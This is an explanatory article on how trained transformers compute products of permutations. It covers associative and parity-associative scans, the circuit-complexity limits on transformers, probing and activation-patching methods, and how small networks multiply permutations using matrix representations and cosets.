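# How Trained Transformers Compose Permutations: Associative and Parity-Associative Scans

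## The permutation task and the tools used to look inside a model

Permutation composition is the task of finding the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. For example, someone lays out five cards and shuffles them several times, each time in a stated way, and the answer is the final order. An ordinary computer program keeps the current order in memory and updates it after each shuffle. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has no such loop and instead passes the whole sequence through a fixed stack of layers. Transformers can still learn the task, at least for sequences up to some length, and the task is simple enough that researchers can check in detail what a trained network computes.

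The central study is *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025). They trained transformers to compose permutations and found that the networks learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative scan, each layer joins neighbouring partial products into longer ones. In the parity-associative scan, early layers compute the answer's parity, a coarse property, and a scan computes the rest.

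### Permutations, products and parity

In the notation of Li and colleagues, a permutation is a string of digits, each giving the new position of the corresponding object. The permutation 42315 moves the first object to position four and the fourth to position one, and leaves the others in place, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. The permutation 12534 moves the third object to position five, the fourth to position three and the fifth to position four, so it turns DBCAE into DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 has the same effect as applying 42315 and then 12534. Its first digit is 3 because the first object moves to position four and then to position three.

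Textbooks often write the permutation that acts first on the right, but work on sequence models mostly writes it on the left, so that a product reads in the order of the input. For example, the product of 42315 followed by 12534 is 32514, whereas applying 12534 first gives 42531.

The six permutations of three objects form the group S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set, one operation does nothing, and each can be undone by an operation in the set. Li and colleagues call each permutation in the input an action, a_t, and the product of the actions so far the state, s_t = a_0 a_1 ... a_t. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, use the same left-to-right convention and define each new state as the old state times the new action. Mathematicians call computing such a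 product the word problem of the group, where a "word" is any sequence of the group's elements.

Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects. For example, 42315 takes one swap, 12534 takes two, and their product 32514 takes three. The same permutation can be built in many ways, some with unnecessary swaps, but the number of swaps is always odd or always even. This property is the permutation's parity. To see why it holds, count the pairs of digits that are out of order. Swapping two neighbours changes this count by exactly one. Swapping two digits d places apart is equivalent to 2d − 1 neighbour swaps, which is an odd number, so every swap changes the count from odd to even or from even to odd. The final arrangement therefore determines whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

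| Permutation | ABCDE becomes | Pairs out of order | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42315 | DBCAE | 5 | odd |
| 12534 | ABDEC | 2 | even |
| 32514 | DBAEC | 5 | odd |

Parities add when permutations multiply. If one permutation takes m swaps and the next takes n, doing all of them in turn builds the product in m + n swaps. With ε equal to 0 for an even permutation and 1 for an odd one,

ε(s_t) = ε(a_0) + ε(a_1) + ... + ε(a_t) (mod 2).

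The order of addition does not matter, so the parity of a state depends only on how many odd actions came before, while the state depends on the exact sequence of actions. Parity gives little information about the state. It splits S5 into 60 even permutations, which form the smaller group A5, and 60 odd ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates that on random inputs, a predictor that is given the parity and guesses the rest is right one time in 60, against one in 120 for blind guessing. In S3, parity leaves three candidates out of six.

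### Why shuffles stand in for state tracking

In many tasks, as in this one, a text gives a series of changes and the reader must work out the final state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a document that describes swapping ball 1 with ball 3, then ball 3 with ball 5, and so on, and then asks where ball 5 is. They also show how to write any sequence of S5 permutations as a sequence of chess moves. The stronger reason for choosing S5 comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them.

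A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it takes when gates run in parallel wherever possible. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of steps. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. TC0 circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 when at least k of them are 1. Their number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

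Multiplying a sequence of permutations is in NC1, because a circuit can multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A hundred permutations take seven rounds. David Barrington proved in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1* (1989) that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1. Any other problem in the class can be rewritten as a sequence of S5 permutations, by a conversion too shallow to solve the hard problems in the class on its own.

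The construction represents "false" by the permutation 12345, which moves nothing, and "true" by a permutation that moves all five objects in a single cycle. To compute the logical AND of two inputs, it uses 23451 as "true" for the first input and 31524 as "true" for the second. It then multiplies four permutations in order: the first input's, the second's, the inverse of the first's, and the inverse of the second's. If either input is false, its two factors do nothing and the other input's two factors cancel, so the product is 12345. If both are true, the product is 35214, which is also a five-cycle. Because the output has the same form as the inputs, the construction can be nested, and a NOT needs only one more fixed permutation. A circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of roughly 4^d permutations, which is still polynomial in length when d is logarithmic.

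The nesting works in S5 because order keeps mattering at every level. In S3 it works only once. The product of two S3 elements and their inverses is always one of the three rotations (123, 231, 312), and rotations commute with each other, so everything cancels at the next level. Groups in which everything eventually cancels this way are called solvable. S3 is solvable and S5 is not, and Barrington's theorem covers every finite non-solvable group.

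S3 is also easier in a constructive sense: its word problem is in TC0. Li and colleagues sketch the argument in an appendix, and it can be filled in as follows. The permutations of three objects are the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, so every action is some number of one-third turns (0, 1 or 2) followed by an optional flip. A flip reverses the direction of any turn that comes after it. The final state therefore has a flip if the number of flips was odd, and its turn is the sum of all the turns modulo 3, each counted forwards or backwards according to whether an even or an odd number of flips came before it. Both are counting problems, and threshold gates count at fixed depth. (The appendix states the relation between a flip a and a turn b as ab = ba⁻¹. That must be a slip for ab = b⁻¹a, since a flip is its own inverse and the printed version would make the two commute.)

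William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can compute only what lies in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track an S5 state over inputs of every length. This limit concerns unbounded length. Multiplying a hundred permutations in pairs takes seven rounds, which is fewer than the layers in a twelve-layer network. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) also notes that the bound does not establish why a model errs on finite test inputs. Membership in TC0 does not mean that training will find the shallow solution, either. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on a solvable group with 60 elements, the networks still needed more layers as the sequences grew longer.

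Results on permutation composition may not carry over to other state-tracking tasks. NC1-completeness concerns converting one problem into another, and it depends on how the problem is written down. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess game is NC1-complete when each move gives only its source and target squares, but standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. They note that one published format for testing whether language models can track objects is not NC1-complete, although a slightly different format is. The theorem doesn't imply that a model reading a story or a program uses the same mechanism as it would on bare permutations, and Li and colleagues leave that question open. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to realistic text by rewriting permutation composition as traces of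 running code, with variables changing places and occasional print statements. Transformers still failed on these traces, while some recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, succeeded.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads its input as a row of positions, and in this task each action occupies one. The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the action at that position, and each layer adds something to it. The network has to store partial results in the residual stream between layers.

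Each layer makes its additions in two steps, attention and feed-forward. In the attention step, each of several heads computes its own weights over the positions up to and including the current one, and adds a weighted mixture of what they hold. The feed-forward step applies a small nonlinear network to each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Li and colleagues used two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2, the feed-forward step follows the attention step, while in Pythia both run in parallel on the same input. After the last layer, a final linear map turns each position's vector into a probability for every possible state.

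The models receive only the actions as input. They output a prediction of s_t at each position t, but these predictions are not fed back into the model. Position 50 therefore cannot simply take the finished answer from position 49 and apply one more action, because that answer is complete only after some layer, and position 50 can use it only in the layers that remain.

### Probes and patches

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. The researcher freezes the trained transformer, runs it on many sequences, records the vector at a given layer and position, and trains the classifier to predict some quantity from that vector. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sequences held out from its training. Li and colleagues trained two probes at each layer, one for the state s_t and one for its parity. If the state probe is at chance at layer 2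 and nearly perfect at layer 8, the state became linearly readable somewhere in between.

A failed linear probe shows only that a network doesn't encode the information linearly, and the network may still hold it in another form. Suppose a network places the six states of S3 at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd states alternating. A linear classifier can pick out each corner, so the state probe scores perfectly. But no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones, so the parity probe does badly even though the network holds the parity.

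A successful probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use that information to produce its output. To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene on its computation, and the standard method is activation patching. Li and colleagues start from a clean sequence a_0, a_1, ..., a_t and build a corrupted one by changing only the first action. Because permutations can always be undone, this change always leads to a different final state, so the two inputs have different correct answers. The researchers run the network on the corrupted input, overwrite some of the vectors at a chosen layer with those recorded from the clean run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the output moves to the clean answer, the overwritten vectors carried information that the rest of the network uses.

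The normalised logit difference puts this on a scale. For any run, let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus the log-probability of the corrupted answer. Then

NLD = (LD of the patched run − LD of the corrupted run) / (LD of the clean run − LD of the corrupted run).

Suppose LD is 10 in the clean run and −10 in the corrupted run. A patch that leaves LD at −10 scores 0, meaning the overwritten vectors made no difference. A patch that raises it to 10 scores 1, meaning those vectors were enough to restore the clean answer. A patch that brings it to 0 scores 0.5, meaning the network gives the two answers equal logits. Because the measure compares only those two answers, an intermediate score can have several explanations, including that the network has switched to a third answer.

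Most of the evidence from Li and colleagues comes from prefix patching, in which they overwrite every position up to some point t at one layer. Since the two inputs differ only in the first action, this shows how far the effect of that action has moved. Suppose that at some layer, restoring positions up to 40 has no effect, but restoring positions up to 60 brings back the clean answer. Then the information about the first action that the final position still needs has moved, by that layer, to somewhere between positions 41 and 60. A score near 0 for a short prefix at a deep layer means that later positions already hold the first action's contribution, not that the action was irrelevant. Repeating the test for every layer and prefix length gives a map, and different algorithms would produce maps of different shapes.

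Li and colleagues also patched suffixes (positions from t up to the second-to-last) and narrow windows. In some runs they overwrote vectors with zeros rather than clean values. In those runs, a score near 1 instead means that the deletion destroyed the network's preference for the right answer.

They caution that a map or probe curve of the expected shape is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses a given algorithm, since the network could produce the same shape by some messier method.

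### The training setup

For each of S3 and S5, Li and colleagues generated a million distinct sequences of 100 permutations, using 90 percent for training and 10 percent for analysis. Even for S3 there are 6^100 possible sequences, so a network cannot do well on the task by memorising whole sequences.

Their default model was Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters and 12 layers, already trained on ordinary text. They also used larger Pythia models, GPT-2 models, and models from both families with random starting weights. They trained each model for 20 passes through the data, or about 140,000 updates, using the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 sequences.

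The loss scores the model at every position, not only at the end:

L = − Σ log p(s_t | a_0 ... a_t), summed over t = 0 to 99.

Labelling every position gives the model far more help than a single label at the end of the sequence would. Position 0 only has to copy its action, position 1 has to multiply two permutations, position 3 has to multiply four, and so on up to a hundred, so every training sequence includes easier versions of its longest problem. Merrill and colleagues also labelled every step, and say they did so to make the right function as easy to learn as possible. Li and colleagues' findings therefore describe what transformers learn with dense supervision on random inputs, with at least twelve layers in the default and larger models. Under those conditions, runs that differed only in the order of the training data could still learn different mechanisms.

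## The associative scan, layer by layer

The product of a sequence of permutations is the same however they are grouped, as long as their order stays the same. For example, one can compute a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 from left to right, or compute a_0 a_1 and a_2 a_3 separately and then multiply the results. This property, associativity, is the only fact about permutations that the scan needs. It lets a network multiply short stretches of the sequence at many positions at once, then combine the products of neighbouring stretches to cover longer ones.

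### The rule and its proof

A block is a run of consecutive actions, or the product of that run. Let h(t, l) be the block that position t holds after layer l. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own action, so h(t, 0) = a_t. Li and colleagues write the work of layer l as

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) h(t, l − 1).

At layer l, each position fetches the block held 2^(l−1) places earlier and multiplies it by its own block, with the earlier block on the left. The distance is 1 at the first layer and doubles at each layer after that.

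The claim to prove is that after layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l actions:

h(t, l) = a_(t−2^l+1) ... a_t.

If position t has fewer than 2^l actions up to and including its own, then after layer l it holds the product of all of them, which is the state s_t. The proof is by induction on the layers. At l = 0 the claim is h(t, 0) = a_t. Suppose it holds after layer l − 1. Position t then holds the product of the last 2^(l−1) actions, and position t − 2^(l−1) holds the product of the 2^(l−1) actions immediately before those. Multiplying the two gives the product of the last 2^l actions. Because multiplication is associative, the grouping does not matter, and putting the fetched block on the left keeps the earlier actions first.

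Near the start of the sequence, position t − 2^(l−1) may have fewer than 2^(l−1) actions behind it. Its block then runs back to a_0, and so does the joined block. If position t − 2^(l−1) doesn't exist, position t already covers every action from a_0 to a_t, and the layer doesn't change it.

A position is therefore finished once 2^l is at least t + 1, which takes log2(t + 1) layers, rounded up. The last position in a sequence of 100 needs seven. After layer 6, position 99 holds a_36 ... a_99, the last 64 actions. Layer 7 fetches from position 35, which already holds a_0 ... a_35, and the join gives s_99. (Li and colleagues print the stopping condition as l ≤ log(t + 1), which is exact only when t + 1 is a power of two. Under it, position 2 would stop after one layer with a_1 a_2 and never take in a_0. Rounding the logarithm up fixes this.)

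### Eight permutations of three objects

Take the S3 sequence 213, 231, 231, 132, 231, 321, 213, 312. The scan needs three layers for eight actions.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 213 | 231 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 |
| After layer 1 | 213 | 321 | 312 | 321 | 213 | 213 | 312 | 132 |
| After layer 2 | 213 | 321 | 132 | 123 | 321 | 312 | 132 | 312 |
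| After layer 3 | 213 | 321 | 132 | 123 | 231 | 213 | 123 | 312 |

In layer 1, every position multiplies the previous action by its own. Position 1 computes 213 followed by 231. The first object moves to position two and then three, the second moves to position one and then back to two, and the third stays at position three and then moves to one, so the product is 321.

In layer 2, every position attends to the position two places back. Position 3 multiplies the 321 held at position 1 by its own 321. Both swap the first and third objects, so they cancel and the result is 123. Position 7 multiplies the 213 at position 5 by its own 132 and gets 312, which is the combined effect of the last four actions.

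In layer 3, position 7 attends four places back to position 3, which holds 123. The product of 123 and 312 is 312, the final state.

Composing the actions one at a time gives the running products 213, 321, 132, 123, 231, 213, 123 and 312. These match the bottom row of the table at every position.

### A block is a map from one arrangement to another

Position 7 holds 312 after both layer 2 and layer 3. After layer 2, this value is the combined effect of only the last four actions. It equals the final state here because the first four actions happen to cancel. If the first action were 123 instead of 213, the first four would multiply to 213 and the correct final state would be 132. Position 7 would still hold 312 after layer 2, because its block does not include the first action.

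If a block lacks even one action, and that action is equally likely to be any permutation in the group, the block gives no information about the state or its parity. The answer therefore appears at a position all at once, in the layer that joins the last missing stretch of actions to the block.

Li and colleagues describe the scan as storing maps from initial to final states. The difference between a map and a state is easy to miss in permutation composition, because the same string of digits can name a rearrangement or the order that results from it. It is clearer when following one ball among five. Someone working step by step only has to remember which of the five places the ball is in. A scan has to store more, because a block from the middle of the sequence does not determine where the ball was when the block began. It has to store where the ball would end up from each of the five places,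 which is the whole permutation.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) make the same point about finite-state machines in general. They study semiautomata, which consist of a finite set of states Q and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. They encode a block as a list with one entry per state. For example, the list 1 1 2 describes a block that sends states 1 and 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. For permutations of five objects, the list is the digit string, so 42315 sends place 1 to 4, place 2 to 2, and so on. They note that a fast parallel solution seems counterintuitive to anyone who expects the network's intermediate vectors to represent states.

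### What attention and the feed-forward step must do

In layer l, attention has to bring the vector from position t − 2^(l−1) to position t. The distance 2^(l−1) depends on the layer, not on the actions, so a head can find the right position from position information alone. The head also has to put nearly all its weight on that position, because a blend of the vectors for two different blocks represents neither block.

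The network must be able to tell the fetched block from the block already there. If attention added the fetched block to the same dimensions with the same encoding, the sum would be the same whichever block came first. But order matters, since 213 followed by 231 is 321, while 231 followed by 213 is 132. Liu and colleagues' construction avoids this problem by using two sets of dimensions, one for the left factor and one for the right.

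The feed-forward step then replaces the two blocks with their product. S3 has 36 ordered pairs of permutations and S5 has 14,400. A network could store the products in a table or learn a more efficient method based on the group's structure. A transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so each layer must also keep the old block from interfering with the new one. It can subtract the old block, or write the new one into unused dimensions for the next layer to read.

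A transformer avoids timing problems in these steps because all positions in a layer read the output of the previous layer, so no position can pick up a neighbour's block after the neighbour has updated it. Processors running the scan in place must read the old values before others overwrite them, as Black warns in *parallel prefix computation*, an entry in a dictionary of algorithms.

### One action per layer, and all actions at once

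A network could instead simulate the shuffles one by one. In the sequential algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, position t holds only its own action a_t until layer t, when it takes the state s_(t−1) from its left neighbour and multiplies it by a_t. Each layer finishes one more position, so a twelve-layer network computes the state at only 13 of the 100 positions, 0 through 12.

| Positions finished after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
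| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Pairwise scan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 | 100 |

Having each layer perform several steps does not make this method practical unless the network exploits the structure of the group. Liu and colleagues consider a network with √T layers that each carry out √T consecutive steps, where T is the sequence length. They calculate that its width must grow at least in proportion to |Σ|^√T if it doesn't use the group's structure, where |Σ| is the number of possible input symbols. For 100 permutations, the network has ten layers of ten steps each, and |Σ|^√T is about 60 million for S3 and 6 × 10^20 for S5.

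A network could finish every position within a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. S3 allows this because its states reduce to two counts, one of flips and one of turns. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed depth is enough for every solvable semiautomaton, meaning one whose transitions contain no non-solvable group. Their general bound is on the order of |Q|² log |Q| layers, where |Q| is the number of states, and doesn't depend on the sequence length T. This depth can still be large, so a scan may need fewer layers for short sequences.

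If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can compose S5 permutations at every sequence length T. Liu and colleagues state this limit for every non-solvable semiautomaton (Theorem 4), even if the width grows polynomially in T. Width has to be limited in some way, because a very wide network of constant depth could memorise the answer to every possible input.

### The scan in classical parallel computing

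Parallel computing used the scan long before transformers. Hillis and Steele (1986) describe algorithms for machines with tens of thousands of processors or more, where each processor holds one item of data. The algorithms, most of which they say had already appeared elsewhere, use a number of processors proportional to the size of the problem and typically finish in logarithmic time. One of them computes all the running totals of a list of numbers with the same doubling look-back as above, using addition instead of permutation multiplication.

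Slides from UCSB state that a scan works with any associative operation, not just addition, and include matrix multiplication, in which order matters. Composing permutations is a special case of matrix multiplication, since a permutation can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones.

MIT's lecture notes *Parallel Prefix* distinguish computing all the running totals from computing only the last one. The last total alone can be computed with a tree, by splitting the list in half, adding up each half and combining the two. This takes n − 1 multiplications for n items, the same as working from left to right. The scan takes more because, at layer l, every position from 2^(l−1) onwards performs a multiplication. Eight items therefore take 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 multiplications instead of 7, and a hundred take 573 instead of 99. Slides from Georgia Tech (2024) give the scan's total work as O(n log n) and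 its longest chain of dependent steps as O(log n), and classify it as not work-efficient.

The extra multiplications add no computation in a transformer, because each layer applies the same attention and feed-forward steps at every position, whether or not that position's result is needed. Li and colleagues also train with a label at every position, so the model has to produce all the running products, and a tree that computes only the final one would not be enough.

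### Theorems on logarithmic depth

Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can run this scan. Their Theorem 1 covers every semiautomaton, every starting state and every length T ≥ 1. It establishes that a transformer with ⌈log2 T⌉ layers can simulate the semiautomaton at length T (the brackets mean rounding up). The embedding dimension is 2|Q| + 2, the feed-forward width is |Q|² + |Q|, and each layer has two attention heads and a three-layer feed-forward network. The norms of the weights are at most

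max{4|Q| + 2, 10T √(log |Q| + log T)}.

For one ball among five places, |Q| is 5, so each position needs a vector of only 12 numbers and the stated feed-forward width is 30. (The proof itself uses 4|Q|² + |Q| hidden units, which is 105, so the stated width is right only up to a constant factor.)

The proof follows the scan directly. In layer l, one head attends to position t itself and the other to position t − 2^(l−1). The position code places each position at a point on a circle, and a head attends a fixed distance back by rotating that point through a fixed angle. When T is large, neighbouring points lie close together, so the head needs large weights to pick one out, which is why T appears in the bound on the norms. The construction keeps the stray attention below 0.1/(|Q|T), or 0.0002 for five places and a hundred positions. The feed-forward network then composes the two lists of |Q|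 entries.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, object that this construction is far from an ordinary transformer. Its parameters change with the input length, so it does not yield a single network that works at every length. It also leaves out residual connections and assumes special position codes. They prove a version that avoids these problems but assumes attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions and a learned mask that selects which dimensions each layer reads.

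Their result concerns regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can accept, such as the set of S5 sequences whose product is 12345. The network is a universal transformer, which repeats a block of layers as many times as the input requires. An (s, r, t)-universal transformer has s initial layers, r repeated layers and t final layers. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any regular language L over an alphabet Σ and an end marker $ outside Σ, there is a (0, 8, 9)-universal transformer with causal masking that, given any string w$, determines whether w is in L by running its repeated block ⌈log2 |w|⌉ times. This takes 8⌈log2 |w|⌉ + 9 layers in total, or 65 for a hundred permutations. If each layer may have its own weights, the total falls to 4⌈log2 |w|⌉ + 5 (Corollary 1.1), or 33 for a hundred permutations.

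Corollary 1.2 restates the result in terms of depth. For any depth d, some d-layer transformer recognises strings of length up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1. This formula gives 54 for 32 layers, but the paper's introduction gives 107, which seems to come from not rounding the logarithm. For 12 layers, the formula guarantees only length 2. The theorems give sufficient depths but leave open whether fewer layers would do. Liu and colleagues' construction needs seven layers for the same hundred permutations, but it uses a more permissive definition of a layer.

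The proof by Merrill and Sabharwal builds a tree rather than a full scan. Positions that still take part are called active. At the start every position is active, then every second one, then every fourth, and after l rounds each active position holds the product of the 2^l actions ending there. A position that drops out may hold a piece that no later join will include, and the end marker collects these pieces. With a hundred actions, the marker first picks up the block of the last 4, then the 32 before them, then the first 64, and puts each new piece on the left. Most of the eight repeated layers determine which positions stay active, by counting the active positions so far and checking whether the count is even. Only the marker ends up with the correct product, so this theorem does not directly cover a task with a label at every position.

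Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth and reach are related in practice. They trained ordinary transformers on A5, the even permutations in S5, with 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 actions. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded n, the furthest position at which the best run reached at least 95% accuracy. The results fit the line

d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8,

with r² = 0.93, so doubling the length took about five more layers. Extra width helped far less. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven positions.

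Merrill and Sabharwal emphasise that 4.8 is close to the 4 layers per doubling in Corollary 1.1. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because the 4 comes from one particular construction, and the construction of Liu and colleagues needs only 1 layer per doubling. The logarithmic shape is better evidence, but any mechanism whose reach grows exponentially with depth would produce a similar line, so the fit does not show that the networks were scanning.

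### Joining more than two blocks per layer

A layer of the scan could join k blocks instead of two by fetching k − 1 earlier blocks and multiplying them all with its own. By the same induction, each position would then hold the product of its last k^l actions after layer l. Depth would still grow as the logarithm of the length, but with base k instead of 2. However, the feed-forward step would have to handle every combination of k blocks.

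| Blocks joined (k) | Layers for 100 actions | Combinations in S3 | Combinations in S5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 36 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 5 | 216 | 1,728,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,296 | 207,360,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 7,776 | about 25 billion |
| 10 | 2 | about 60 million | about 6 × 10^20 |

These are the sizes of complete lookup tables, and a network that exploits the structure of the group may need much less. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks without attention that receive k group elements together and output their product. They found that these networks need a width on the order of 2^k. This is far smaller than a complete table and manageable for k = 3 or 4, but for k = 100 it would be about 10^30. They also constructed deeper networks that compute the product in about log k layers by multiplying adjacent pairs.

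If the base k grows in proportion to log T, the number of combinations stays polynomial in T, and the depth falls to about log T / log log T. For S5 this depth still grows without limit, as Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues requires if TC0 and NC1 differ. Their remark that their depth bounds are optimal therefore holds in the sense that no constant depth is enough, though a solution can use fewer than log2 T layers.

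The number of layers per join matters for the models that Li and colleagues trained. In GPT-2, the feed-forward step follows attention, so one layer can complete one join, and seven of the twelve layers are enough for a hundred actions. In Pythia, the two steps run in parallel, so the multiplication can only happen in the layer after the fetch. The next fetch needs the finished product, so a strictly pairwise scan takes two layers per join. Twelve layers would then allow six joins, which cover only 64 actions.

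A twelve-layer Pythia model would have to depart from the pairwise rule to cover all hundred. Joining three blocks at a time would take five joins, or ten layers, and joining four would take eight layers. Attention could also carry out part of a multiplication, because a head's attention weights can depend on the block that its own position holds.

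## How a network multiplies two permutations

Each join in a scan needs a layer that takes two permutations and returns their product. Researchers have studied this multiplication in small networks that receive only two permutations, a and b, and output ab. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that such networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the same kind of network, trained on the same task, sorts permutations into classes. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a structure that accounts for both sets of observations, though only in about half of the networks examined.

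The main network in all three studies has no attention and a single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues. Neuron i stores a number l_i(a) for every possible left factor and a number r_i(b) for every possible right factor. It adds the two and applies a ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. The score of a candidate answer c is then

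score(c) = Σ u_i(c) ReLU(l_i(a) + r_i(b)), summed over the neurons,

and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. Only the ReLU lets a and b interact. Without it, the score would be one term from a plus one from b.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in S5 for 250,000 passes. The networks first memorised the training pairs and became accurate on the others only much later, a delay known as grokking.

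### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a of a group, so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). It is irreducible if no smaller subspace, other than zero, is preserved by all its matrices. Every representation of a finite group breaks down into irreducible ones, and S3 has three.

The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, so it is parity again, with multiplication in place of addition modulo 2. The two-dimensional representation treats the permutations as symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with a rotation for each turn and a reflection for each flip. For example,

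ρ(231) = [−1/2, −√3/2; √3/2, −1/2] and ρ(213) = [1, 0; 0, −1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying ρ(213) by ρ(231) gives ρ(321). All six matrices differ, so the matrix identifies the permutation, which the sign alone cannot do.

The squares of the dimensions of a group's irreducible representations add up to the size of the group, which for S3 is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the standard representation, comes from writing each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones and removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, which no permutation changes. Multiplying each matrix of the standard representation by the permutation's sign gives the other.

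### The matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). This product equals ρ(abc⁻¹). Its trace is largest when it is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab.

With the two-dimensional representation of S3, the right answer scores 2, the other two candidates of the same parity score −1, and the three of opposite parity score 0. The sign representation adds 1 to every candidate with the right parity and subtracts 1 from the rest. The totals become 3, 0 and −1, so the right answer's lead over the next-highest candidates grows from 2 to 3.

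The evidence comes mainly from one network trained on S5. Its scores correlated only with the traces of the sign and standard representations, and those traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The stored numbers for the inputs filled only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 1 for the sign representation and 4 × 4 = 16 for the standard representation. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two never fired.

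Only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons lay in the directions of ρ(ab), and most of the rest depended on a alone or b alone. But deleting the ρ(ab) part for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Deleting the parts that depended on one factor alone left the loss unchanged.

The researchers could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

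st = ½(|s + t| − |s − t|),

and two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value, since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). Four neurons are therefore enough. (The paper's formula adds all four neurons, which would give a constant. The output weights it reports supply the missing minus signs.) This works because s and t are always 1 or −1. For the larger matrices, the authors only suggest that the ReLUs do something similar.

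Across 50 training runs on S5, the networks consistently learned the sign first and usually learned the standard representation later. Some networks with smaller hidden layers never generalised, but they also learned the sign early.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues found that the numbers each neuron stores take only a few distinct values. Consider a neuron that tests whether the product moves object 1 to position 3. The first permutation moves object 1 to some position p, and the second moves the object at some position q to position 3, so the product moves object 1 to position 3 exactly when p = q. The neuron gives positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its left number is the value of p and its right number is minus the value of q, so they sum to zero exactly when p = q.

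For example, 42315 moves object 1 to position 4, which gives −2. The permutation 12534 moves the object at position 4 to position 3, which gives 2. The sum is 0, and the product 32514 moves object 1 to position 3. If the second permutation were 12345, q would be 3 and the sum would be −2. The ReLU would again output 0, the same as for a match. A second neuron with both numbers negated would output 2, so the pair distinguishes the two cases. When either neuron fires, the output weights raise the scores of permutations that do not move object 1 to position 3. Such tests for all 25 combinations of object and position determine the whole permutation.

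The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S5. Sorting permutations by where they move object 1 divides S5 into five classes of 24, called cosets. The cosets of two factors usually don't determine the coset of their product, so the neuron has to sort its two factors by different criteria. The exception in S5 is parity, which sorts permutations into the two cosets of A5, even and odd. The parities of the factors determine the parity of the product. A subgroup whose cosets combine this way is called normal, and the cosets form a smaller group, the quotient.

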